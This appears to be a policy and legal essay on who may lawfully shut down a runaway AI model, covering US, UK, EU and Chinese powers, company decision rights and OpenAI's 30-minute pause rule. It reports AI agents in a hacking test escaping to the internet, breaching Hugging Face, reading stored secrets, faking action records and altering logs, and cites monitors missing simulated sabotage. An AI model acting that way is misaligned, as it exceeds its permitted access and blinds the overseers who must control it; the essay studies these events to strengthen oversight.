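On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

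It is disputed whether the government had responded to a false alarm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the alarm was false. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. On that view, the danger was the model's general ability to hack, and one weak jailbreak is little evidence for or against that danger.

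Anthropic cut off access within hours of receiving the order, a letter signed by a cabinet secretary, so requiring a senior official's signature need not cause much delay when that official is available. The four members of Congress also asked how long officials spent deciding, which is harder to establish.

This may also be the American power that a duty officer could most easily use. Under section 744.22(b), as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau "may inform" a company that it needs a licence. The section does not specify the rank of the official who does so. Under a stricter neighbouring rule on certain cameras, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), only a deputy assistant secretary, or someone acting at his direction, may give notice. That notice can be oral, but the deputy assistant secretary must sign a written version within two working days. American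 courts presume that an agency may subdelegate to its own staff, so the bureau could probably authorize a duty officer to give notice under section 744.22(b).

An export order would do little if a model had escaped its operator's control, because it restricts foreign access but lets the company keep running the model for itself and for Americans. Such an order took Fable 5 offline only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

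### Older American powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A model that escapes from an American company is hard to describe as a foreign threat, at least until copies of it are found overseas.

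The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, and make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. It does not require a foreign threat. A government lawyer might argue that allocating computing facilities includes taking them away from a dangerous model. But Congress passed the Act to get things made, and a department that first tried this argument during an emergency would take a large legal risk.

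### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would fill this gap with a dedicated power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Lieu wanted the government to have clear authority to shut down "rogue AI models", according to his statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, if their operators offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

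These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary would have to act "through the Director" of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

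The Secretary may act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", but only one kind of covered incident requires actual harm: unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A covered incident also occurs if a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore act before a model had hurt anybody, for example if it had gained unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model and that anyone would need to copy it.

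Even so, the bill requires one of these things to have happened. It sets no standard of proof, and the government could argue that a determination may rest on incomplete evidence. But if there is a 30% chance that an alert is genuine, the Secretary would be determining that something had occurred when it probably had not. The bill uses a lower threshold in its passage on the safeguards that companies might have to maintain, which refers to graduated measures that apply on "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". The emergency power omits that phrase, and a court would probably assume that the omission was deliberate.

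The bill also limits the order to "the covered entity at issue", which is normally the AI company. A cloud provider that only rents out computers would seem to fall outside the bill, although one that sold access to the model itself might be covered. If the AI company did not respond, the Secretary would have no clear power to order the company renting it computers to act instead.

The bill sets no date on which a shutdown order lapses, so a mistaken one would stand until the Secretary or a court lifted it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown would continue in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A company that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million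 a day, compared with $2 million for other breaches. The penalty could be imposed only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The bill also excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, even though the sponsors' allies could cite that attack as the best argument for it. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion may fit this case poorly because Lieu's office had a text containing it by 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so one could argue that the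 exclusion ends when a model breaks out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on those words.

The drafters seem to have assumed that the government would know about an incident and that the right people would be available. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but an official may have only two hours to act. The bill has no procedure for when the Secretary cannot be reached, and the duty to consult adds two advisers who must also be available. If each of the three is unreachable on one night in twenty, independently of the others, at least one will be unreachable on about one night in seven. Deputies could perhaps stand in for the two advisers, which would make this less likely.

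A court might let CISA's Director decide for the Secretary, because the Secretary must act through the Director. The case for letting a duty officer decide is much weaker. The bill also gives no authority or protection to an engineer who shuts a model down before an order arrives, or to a CISA official who calls to ask her to do so.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then chair the House Democratic caucus and his party will control the House.

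### Britain's general power and the shutdown power it declined

British ministers already hold a much broader power. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The King makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. Senior ministers include the Prime Minister and every Secretary of State.

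The minister must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent or control some part of it, and that the need is urgent. Existing law must also be too slow or too weak to do this. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days at most even if approved.

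Because this power can be used when an emergency is "about to occur", it is better suited to prevention than the American bill, but the Act's definition of an emergency may not cover an AI threat early enough. A threat to national security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism, and an AI system acting on its own is neither. The minister would have to rely on a threat of serious damage to human welfare, which the Act defines to include loss of life and disruption to energy, money, communications and health services. A model attacking the power grid would plainly qualify, but one that had only copied itself to a few rented servers might not, even though it would be easiest to stop at that stage.

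A duty officer cannot make emergency regulations, but the regulations can give any specified person the power to issue orders, even oral ones. A department could draft regulations in advance that name the duty officer's post, then ask a Secretary of State to sign them when an emergency begins. The officer would then have legal power within limits that a minister had just approved. This would still require a minister to be reachable, and the government has little practice at making emergency regulations, having used other statutes even for the COVID-19 pandemic.

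Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more direct power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). It would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

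The amendment would have required data centres to maintain secure channels to the minister and rehearse shutdowns, so that a night manager would recognize a real order. It would also have required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days. A person designated by the minister could have turned systems off, but only on a reasonable belief that somebody had broken, was breaking or might be about to break the rules on preparedness. A duty officer designated in this way might therefore have had clearer authority to shut down a data centre that skipped its drills than one hosting a runaway model.

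MPs debated the amendment on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). It was evidently not added to the bill, since by September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was proposing a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The government rejected the idea that month. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. This objection has some force, because a British order would have little practical effect on a data centre in Virginia. It is a weaker objection to a power over data centres in Britain, which might be running the same model or hosting copies of it.

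On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection might reveal a dangerous model earlier, but it would not itself let ministers stop one. The bill separately allows ministers to give directions for national security purposes, which might cover some AI incidents at regulated companies.

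### The European Union and China

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and request that the provider reduce a serious risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

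The Act sets no minimum delay before such a request, so the Commission could in theory move quickly. But its procedures suit routine regulation better than an overnight emergency. The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure, and it must hear the provider before imposing a fine. These powers also concern what companies offer on the European market, so withdrawing a model from sale would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

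China places more of the initial responsibility on local governments. Its leaders added AI risks to the national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Under the Emergency Response Law, the county government where an emergency occurs must act at once to control it and report upwards. But under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve any restriction of network communications across an area. It is unclear how these rules would apply to an AI model running in several provinces, since the Emergency Response Law is written for emergencies with a physical location.

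### How high the power should sit

The most obvious reason to reserve the power for senior officials is that a mistaken shutdown can do a great deal of harm. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An official who shuts down such a model, perhaps cutting off hospitals as well, is weighing one group's safety against another's, and voters can hold a minister to account for that decision more easily than they can a duty officer. A company's rivals may also find a junior officer easier to frighten.

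Restricting emergency powers to senior officials, however, does little to prevent abuse. In February and March 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled the designation unlawful. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". Axios's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin thought the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

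These decisions came from the top of the government, and it took about six months to get that ruling. The officials' seniority did make it easy to see whom to sue and question. Members of Congress could write to Lutnick and cross-examine Kessler about the export controls. But published criteria, a duty to give reasons and quick review would do more to prevent abuse than requiring a more senior official to sign. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly acts through private letters to single companies. His complaint would apply equally to a letter from a duty officer.

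The argument for giving the power to lower-ranking officials is speed, and it is strongest when a model may be spreading and nobody senior can be reached. Legislators could largely address this by allowing any one of several senior people to act alone. If three ministers are each unreachable on one night in twenty, and their absences are unrelated, all three will be unreachable on only one night in 8,000. The real risk is higher, because a summit or a communications failure could make them all unreachable at once. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act already allows any one of several senior people to act, whereas the American bill requires one particular official to consult two others.

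For the remaining nights when no minister can be reached, a legislature could let a duty officer order a short pause and reserve anything longer for a minister. The American camera rule is similar, requiring oral notice first and a senior official's signature within two working days. It is harder to decide what should happen if the pause runs out and the minister still can't be reached. Letting the order lapse would turn the model back on without anyone having decided that it is safe, while letting it continue would give the duty officer the full power after all. A lapse after four or six hours seems the better default, because the officer can use that time to find a minister, but anyone who thinks a single escape could be irreversible will reasonably want the order to continue.

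None of these powers lets the duty officer in the test case give the cloud provider a binding order. In Britain, he should spend the two hours trying to reach every Secretary of State, since any of them could make emergency regulations if the threat met the Act's definition. In the United States, even the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help him, because it requires a determination that an incident has occurred, which a 30% chance does not satisfy, and the order would have to go to the AI company.

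## What AI company staff may decide for themselves

The engineer in the test case starts from a stronger legal position than the duty officer. Her chief executive controls the company's own computers and can share that control by telling her to use it, without a statute to create the power. A signed statement of intent can therefore give her authority to act, whereas the duty officer would learn from it only what his minister wants. But a chief executive can share only the authority the company has, and some of the steps that might contain a runaway model affect people and machines outside the company.

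### Where an employee's authority comes from

The law of agency determines when an employee's act counts as her employer's. Actual authority is permission that the employer has given her. It is express if a job description, policy or message spells it out, and implied if it follows from her role. A company that puts an engineer on call to keep its systems running safely has implicitly allowed her to stop a faulty job.

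The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American courts often follow, extends an employee's actual authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the employer's objectives, as she reasonably understands them when she decides what to do. This is close to commander's intent. A company employee's authority comes partly from her reasonable reading of her superior's wishes, whereas knowing what their superiors wanted did not help the officials in *Adams* and *Giordano*.

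An engineer's reading of a general statement about containment has to be reasonable in light of everything else the company has told her. Companies have internal rules, called decision rights, on who may make which decisions. If one of those rules lets only a vice-president cut off customers, the engineer can't safely assume that the statement overrides it. A chief executive who wants the statement to override the ordinary rules in an emergency should say so in the statement.

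Courts have sometimes let people go beyond their instructions to save property in their care when they couldn't reach the owner, but they have been strict about that condition. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company that sold a load of spoiling tomatoes during a strike had to compensate the owner because it could have asked him first. An engineer who hopes to rely on this kind of authority should keep a record of her attempts to reach whoever could give her instructions.

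Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an employee. If a company leads them to believe she may act for it, the company must usually honour what she does, even if it privately forbade her to do it. The company's own conduct has to create that belief, so her word alone is not enough.

Suppose the AI company has registered the engineer with its cloud provider as an administrator of its account, and at 03:00 she asks the provider's night manager to suspend the account. He can do so without knowing the company's internal rules, and the company would find it hard to sue him for it. The engineer could therefore bring about the cut-off that the duty officer has no power to order. If she broke the company's rules, she would still have to answer for it, because apparent authority gives her no defence against her own employer.

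### Four acts in order of legal risk

Stopping an internal run is the safest of the four. Outsiders seldom have a right to insist that a company keep training or testing a model, so the engineer mainly has to worry about employment law. Most American employees work at will, so a company can dismiss an engineer even for a decision she was entitled to make. A British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss her once she has worked there long enough to qualify for protection. A signed statement of intent makes a dismissal harder to justify in Britain and more embarrassing for the company in both countries.

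Cutting off customers may breach their contracts. Online services commonly reserve the right to suspend customers for security reasons, but a large customer may have negotiated a notice period or an uptime guarantee. If the cut-off breaches those terms, the customer will normally sue the company rather than the engineer, though the company may then blame her for the cost.

The engineer may be able to contain the model without cutting everyone off. Before withdrawing the model, a company can block particular users, limit how many outputs it produces, or disable features such as web access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. Narrow controls reduce the harm from a mistaken stop and make it easier to argue that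 the engineer's response was proportionate. Her decision is much harder if the company has built only an all-or-nothing switch.

Complete withdrawal is technically easy, as Anthropic showed when it cut off Fable 5 worldwide on the evening it received the export-control order. According to a Senate letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, two weeks later, after discussions with the administration. Both companies had been dealing with senior officials, so neither case shows whether an engineer could have cut off or limited access on her own.

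Warning outsiders is riskier for her personally. If she phones a suspected victim, the cloud provider or a government duty desk, she may disclose information that her employment contract requires her to keep confidential, and technical details of a model may be trade secrets. Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. A phone call that harms hardly anyone can therefore expose her to more legal risk than causing an outage that affects thousands of customers, since causing the outage may be part of her job.

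A chief executive can remove most of that risk with a sentence saying whom the engineer may call and what she may tell them. The statement in the test case has no such sentence, but the engineer can still reduce the risk by disclosing very little. Asking "Please check whether anyone is misusing this account" reveals much less than describing what her company's model has been doing.

Accessing somebody else's systems carries the greatest legal risk. The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorized access is an offence only if the person knows it is unauthorized. Neither statute has a general exception for good motives, and a chief executive cannot authorize access to another company's computers.

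These mental elements can be hard to prove against a company whose model hacks a server. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher but not a lawyer, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear and that OpenAI might not have intended its models' attack on Hugging Face. An engineer who logs in to a stranger's server to delete a copy of her company's model has no such uncertainty to rely on, so she could be in a worse legal position than the company whose model put the copy there.

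AI company staff should ask the owner of another company's server to act on it. When OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had collected, they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Asking works only if someone at the other company answers.

### What OpenAI's staff decided in the summer of 2026

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests involved. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders who handled the security alerts in early July did not realize how significant that communication was. Reporting it to them would not have breached any duty of confidentiality or stopped anyone's work.

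On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Sustained activity by the agents knocked out that service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt it with tighter controls, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

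OpenAI's next major alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool. On 20 July the company blocked the test from running at all, connected the activity to Hugging Face's breach and told Hugging Face.

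The stops then widened. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 25 July, six days after the alert, OpenAI stopped all training and inference, meaning any running of the model, for the main model and those derived from it. Four days later it shut down a little-used version from the same family, which it had found after the 25 July stop.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in his letter to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had let tests continue after both the June and early July alerts, and called its account of the incident insufficient (Casar, 2026). The complaint about the tests is slightly unfair to the staff who responded on 5 July, since they took the compromised service offline. But the company restarted the tests within two days, before it understood what the agents' communications meant. OpenAI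 concedes in its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have".

Giving engineers more authority may not be enough by itself. Before the June decision, technical staff looked at the evidence and advised carrying on. Their advice was understandable, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, and an alert about it may look like proof that the test is working. They needed a reason to treat unexplained behaviour as grounds for stopping.

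OpenAI has promised to clarify its decision rights for incidents of this kind, including who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Restart approval deserves as much attention as the power to pause or end an activity, because the decision to restart on 7 July put the agents back to work, and they regained access to the internet the next day.

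### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed what its responders must do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models' internal activity, reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

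Anyone who wants to continue a test must now show that nothing is wrong, whereas before the change, anyone who wanted to stop one had to persuade colleagues that stopping was necessary. An engineer who pauses a test because she is uncertain has therefore followed the rule, and she doesn't have to prove later that the emergency was real.

"Conclusively" is a demanding standard. OpenAI attaches no number to it, but if it means at least 95% confidence that the alert is false, the teams must pause whenever there is more than a 5% chance that it is genuine. By the arithmetic of the test case, pausing at 5% has the better expected result only if it would avert more than 20 times as much harm in a real emergency as the pause itself causes. That is easy to believe of an internal test that staff can restart in the morning but much harder to believe of a service that hospitals use overnight, so a company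 shouldn't simply copy the rule into its policy on customers.

The rule might have made a large difference on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had paged responders at once and they had paused the activity at 12:33, they would have acted more than two hours before the stored secrets were stolen, according to the timeline. But the alert came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual account activity, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. The rule requires teams to pause "the relevant activity", so they must first know which activity that is.

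OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company judged this in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behaviour involved. The claim is still plausible, because agents had been openly discussing their plans for days.

One weakness of the rule is that "false alarm" can be read in more than one way. On 27 June responders could have called the alert genuine, because agents were doing something nobody had authorized, or false, because the agents were hacking during a hacking test. A team that prefers to continue will be tempted to choose the second description. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. This should leave less room for that argument.

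The evidence may also be unreliable. According to Casar's letter, outside investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. A responder who clears an alert after reading such logs may be relying on evidence that the suspected agent has edited. This favours the stricter wording, under which a clean log is not conclusive if the model could have changed it.

A third weakness is that the rule depends on people answering their pages. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end tests automatically if they don't respond within a short time, and eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told Casar and Representative Doris Matsui in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities",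 but that it did not supply the logs that members of Congress had requested. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar's reply, which he wrote that day, dates it to 31 August.

The rule against fettering discretion does not prevent a company from using a fixed trigger, such as an automatic shutdown, when it runs its own tests. Whoever sets the threshold can do so during office hours, with time to consult. If the trigger proves too sensitive, that person will have more to explain than the person on call.

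### Who may pause a model at other companies

Most companies' published safety policies concern the slower decision of what to do as a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published such policies, although twenty had committed to doing so since May 2024.

Those policies tend to give the important decisions to senior people. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares three of them:

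- At Anthropic, high-risk cases could go up to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.
- Google DeepMind's policy called for corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, evaluated models and reported to senior management and a board committee.

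These arrangements suit decisions that take days. A council that has to approve a response plan can do little for an engineer who gets an alert at 03:00, unless it has already approved a plan that lets her begin the response. OpenAI now has a rule for both situations, under which its senior bodies still oversee decisions about capability and the staff who receive an alert can pause the activity that caused it.

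Senior management has used the slower kind of pause at least once. In August OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its own policy required a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed at the time that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

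Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors would notice sabotage. In tests that Axios describes, the monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. These figures come from a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the company designed the attacks to be difficult. The results still matter for any company that adopts a 30-minute rule, because responders can't pause something that never triggers an alert.

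Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger lines. Some now make the pledge conditional on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and grades companies harshly, but a change in a published pledge is fairly easy to check.

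That change affects staff's legal position, because an engineer's implied authority depends on what she can reasonably believe her company wants. If its published policy promises to pause when a model becomes dangerous, she can cite that promise. If the policy makes a pause depend on what rivals are doing, she would have to guess at a commercial judgement that nobody would expect her to make. An explicit statement of intent therefore becomes more valuable as the company's public commitments weaken.

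It is also hard for outsiders to know what companies have told their staff. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that studies safety practices at leading AI companies, found that few of them had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, one of several news reports that repeated the finding in late summer, wrongly dates the Hugging Face breach to late August, but it describes the finding carefully. Guidelight counted only published plans, so a company might have a good one that it keeps private, perhaps for the sensible reason that a model could read a public one, but a cloud provider or a duty officer can't coordinate with a plan they have never seen.

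### Whether engineers should be able to stop a model on their own

The main argument for letting technical staff trigger a pause is speed, since a chief executive woken at 03:00 would mostly have to rely on their description of the alert. Briefly pausing an internal run by mistake would lose some computing time and delay an experiment, and it would affect only what the company owns.

Toyota's factories use a similar rule. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and the assembly line stops when it reaches a set point unless a team leader has dealt with the problem by then. The worker doesn't need permission and doesn't have to be right. Toyota can tolerate this because a stop usually lasts minutes. AI companies should expect longer stops, since it took OpenAI's staff most of a day to work out what the 19 July alert meant.

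False alarms become a serious objection once customers are involved. OpenAI already lets software stop a customer's conversation with some of its models, and its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system can flag legitimate activity. Interrupting one conversation is a nuisance, but an engineer who responds to an equally doubtful flag by switching the model off interrupts every customer, some of whom may be using it for something urgent.

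Frequent false alarms also make people less careful. An engineer who has paused 30 runs and found nothing wrong each time will be tempted to clear the next alert quickly, and her colleagues in research will encourage her to. The formal standard would still be conclusive proof, but in practice she would be back in the same position as the on-call staff on 27 June. A company could watch for this by reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts as well as the unnecessary pauses.

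Some engineers may also want the run to continue because their project or promotion depends on it. OpenAI pages its research team alongside its safety and security teams. This makes sense because researchers understand the experiment best, but it may let the people with the most to lose from a pause help decide whether the alert is false. Read literally, the rule limits this danger. If the safety team remains unconvinced, the three teams have not conclusively determined that the alert is false, and they should pause.

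Other engineers may be too ready to shut systems down. Several Anthropic researchers have publicly warned that rogue AI could destroy humanity. An engineer who believes this could think delay so harmful that even a 1% chance that an alert is genuine would justify shutting down everything the company runs. She may be right, but she would no longer be acting on her chief executive's intent.

Any responder should be able to pause an internal run alone, but she should have to report it immediately, and someone outside the project should approve the restart. This would address both problems better than removing engineers' authority to stop anything. Under these rules, an engineer with a private agenda could delay a run by a few hours and would have to explain it the next morning. Cutting off customers does more damage, so a second person should agree to it if one can be reached, and the first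 step should be the narrowest that would contain the model.

The engineer in the test case may stop the company's own runs at once. Under a rule like OpenAI's she would be expected to, because a 70% chance of a false alarm is far from conclusive. Her chief executive's statement probably also lets her restrict what the model can do for customers, but she should cut them off completely only if narrower limits would fail and no internal rule reserves that decision for someone else. She may not enter another company's systems to look for copies of the model.

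## Acting without legal power and seeking approval later

If no statute or delegation covers his order, the duty officer could still send the cloud provider a letter that looks binding and later defend himself by citing the danger. A court might excuse him on grounds of necessity. Parliament might approve what he did, or at least protect him from the consequences. Past cases suggest that legislatures are more forgiving than courts but can take years to act.

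### Necessity

Necessity is the defence that someone broke the law because nothing else would have prevented a greater harm. English judges have drawn on a test by the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, notably in 2000, when the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins although the operation would kill one of them. Stephen's test has three requirements:

- The act must be needed to avoid inevitable and irreparable harm.
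- It must go no further than is reasonably necessary.
- The harm it does must not be out of proportion to the harm it avoids.

The duty officer would struggle to meet this test. Harm with a 30% chance of being real is hardly inevitable. Courts often make allowances for reasonable mistakes, but he hasn't mistaken a false alarm for a real one, since he knows the alert is probably false. He also has a lawful alternative, which is to explain his reasons to the provider and ask it to cut the company off. Until the night manager refuses, it is hard to argue that a sham order was necessary.

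Courts have been more willing to excuse officials who destroyed property to stop a fire. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California excused San Francisco's chief magistrate for blowing up a house in the path of a blaze. A shutdown, like a firebreak, sacrifices one person's property to stop something from spreading. But that house would have burned anyway, so the owner lost little from the explosion beyond the goods he could still have carried out. In the test case, the company's service had a 70% chance of continuing unharmed without a shutdown.

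Judges are much more reluctant to treat necessity as a source of power than as a defence. A defence excuses one person for one act after a court has heard the facts, whereas a power lets officials plan to repeat the act and requires other people to obey them. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the English judge Lord Camden rejected the argument that "state necessity" entitled the king's messengers to search a writer's house for seditious papers.

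Israel's Supreme Court explained the distinction in 1999, in a case about security officers who used physical force on suspects under official guidelines. It held that an interrogator who reacted to a sudden danger might plead necessity if prosecutors charged him. The government could not use that defence to authorize force in advance, because only the legislature could create such a power. By that reasoning, a court might excuse the duty officer for giving his order, but the order would not have been binding, and the night manager would have been free to ignore it.

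### Locke's prerogative and Gross's model

The English philosopher John Locke thought that rulers could act without the law, and sometimes against it, for the people's good. He called this power prerogative and defined it as "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". He thought it was needed because legislatures cannot foresee everything and may act too slowly. Locke assumed that the people had tacitly agreed to this beforehand. If they thought a ruler had abused the power, no judge on earth could help them, and their remaining remedy was revolt. Revolt is not a practical remedy for smaller harms, such as a clinic losing its software for a night.

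The legal scholar Oren Gross proposed a less drastic check, the extra-legal measures model, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with wars and terrorism in mind, and set natural disasters aside, so applying the model to AI extends his argument.

Gross starts from the premises that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have done little to restrain governments that believed they faced an emergency, and that emergency measures tend to spread into ordinary law. In 1988, for example, the British government restricted suspects' right to silence in Northern Ireland. It defended the change as a measure against terrorism, but the restriction applied to all suspects from the start, and in 1994 Parliament extended almost the same rules to England and Wales.

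Gross concludes that it can be safer for an official to break a law openly than for a legislature to write an exception into it. Under his model, the law stays in force. An official who believes that only an illegal act will avert a catastrophe acts at her own risk, then discloses what she did and admits it was illegal. The public decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. If it refuses, she may lose her job, pay damages or face prosecution.

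A legislature can ratify the act by passing a statute that protects the official from liability, and voters can ratify it by re-electing her. Prosecutors, juries and whoever holds the power of pardon can also reduce the consequences for her. The act can remain illegal in all these cases. Gross separates the practical question of how to avert the disaster from the moral question of whether doing so was wrong, whereas for Locke a good answer to the practical question also settles the moral one.

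President Thomas Jefferson came close to following the model in 1807. After a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was in recess, he bought munitions with money Congress had not authorized, then asked it to approve the spending. Members of all parties broadly accepted his reasoning, partly because the attack had plainly happened. Gross's main example also removes doubt about the danger, since the police are certain that a prisoner has hidden a bomb. He leaves such doubts for the public to weigh afterwards, which gives little guidance to an official facing a 30% alert.

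### Abuse, popularity and the people who pay

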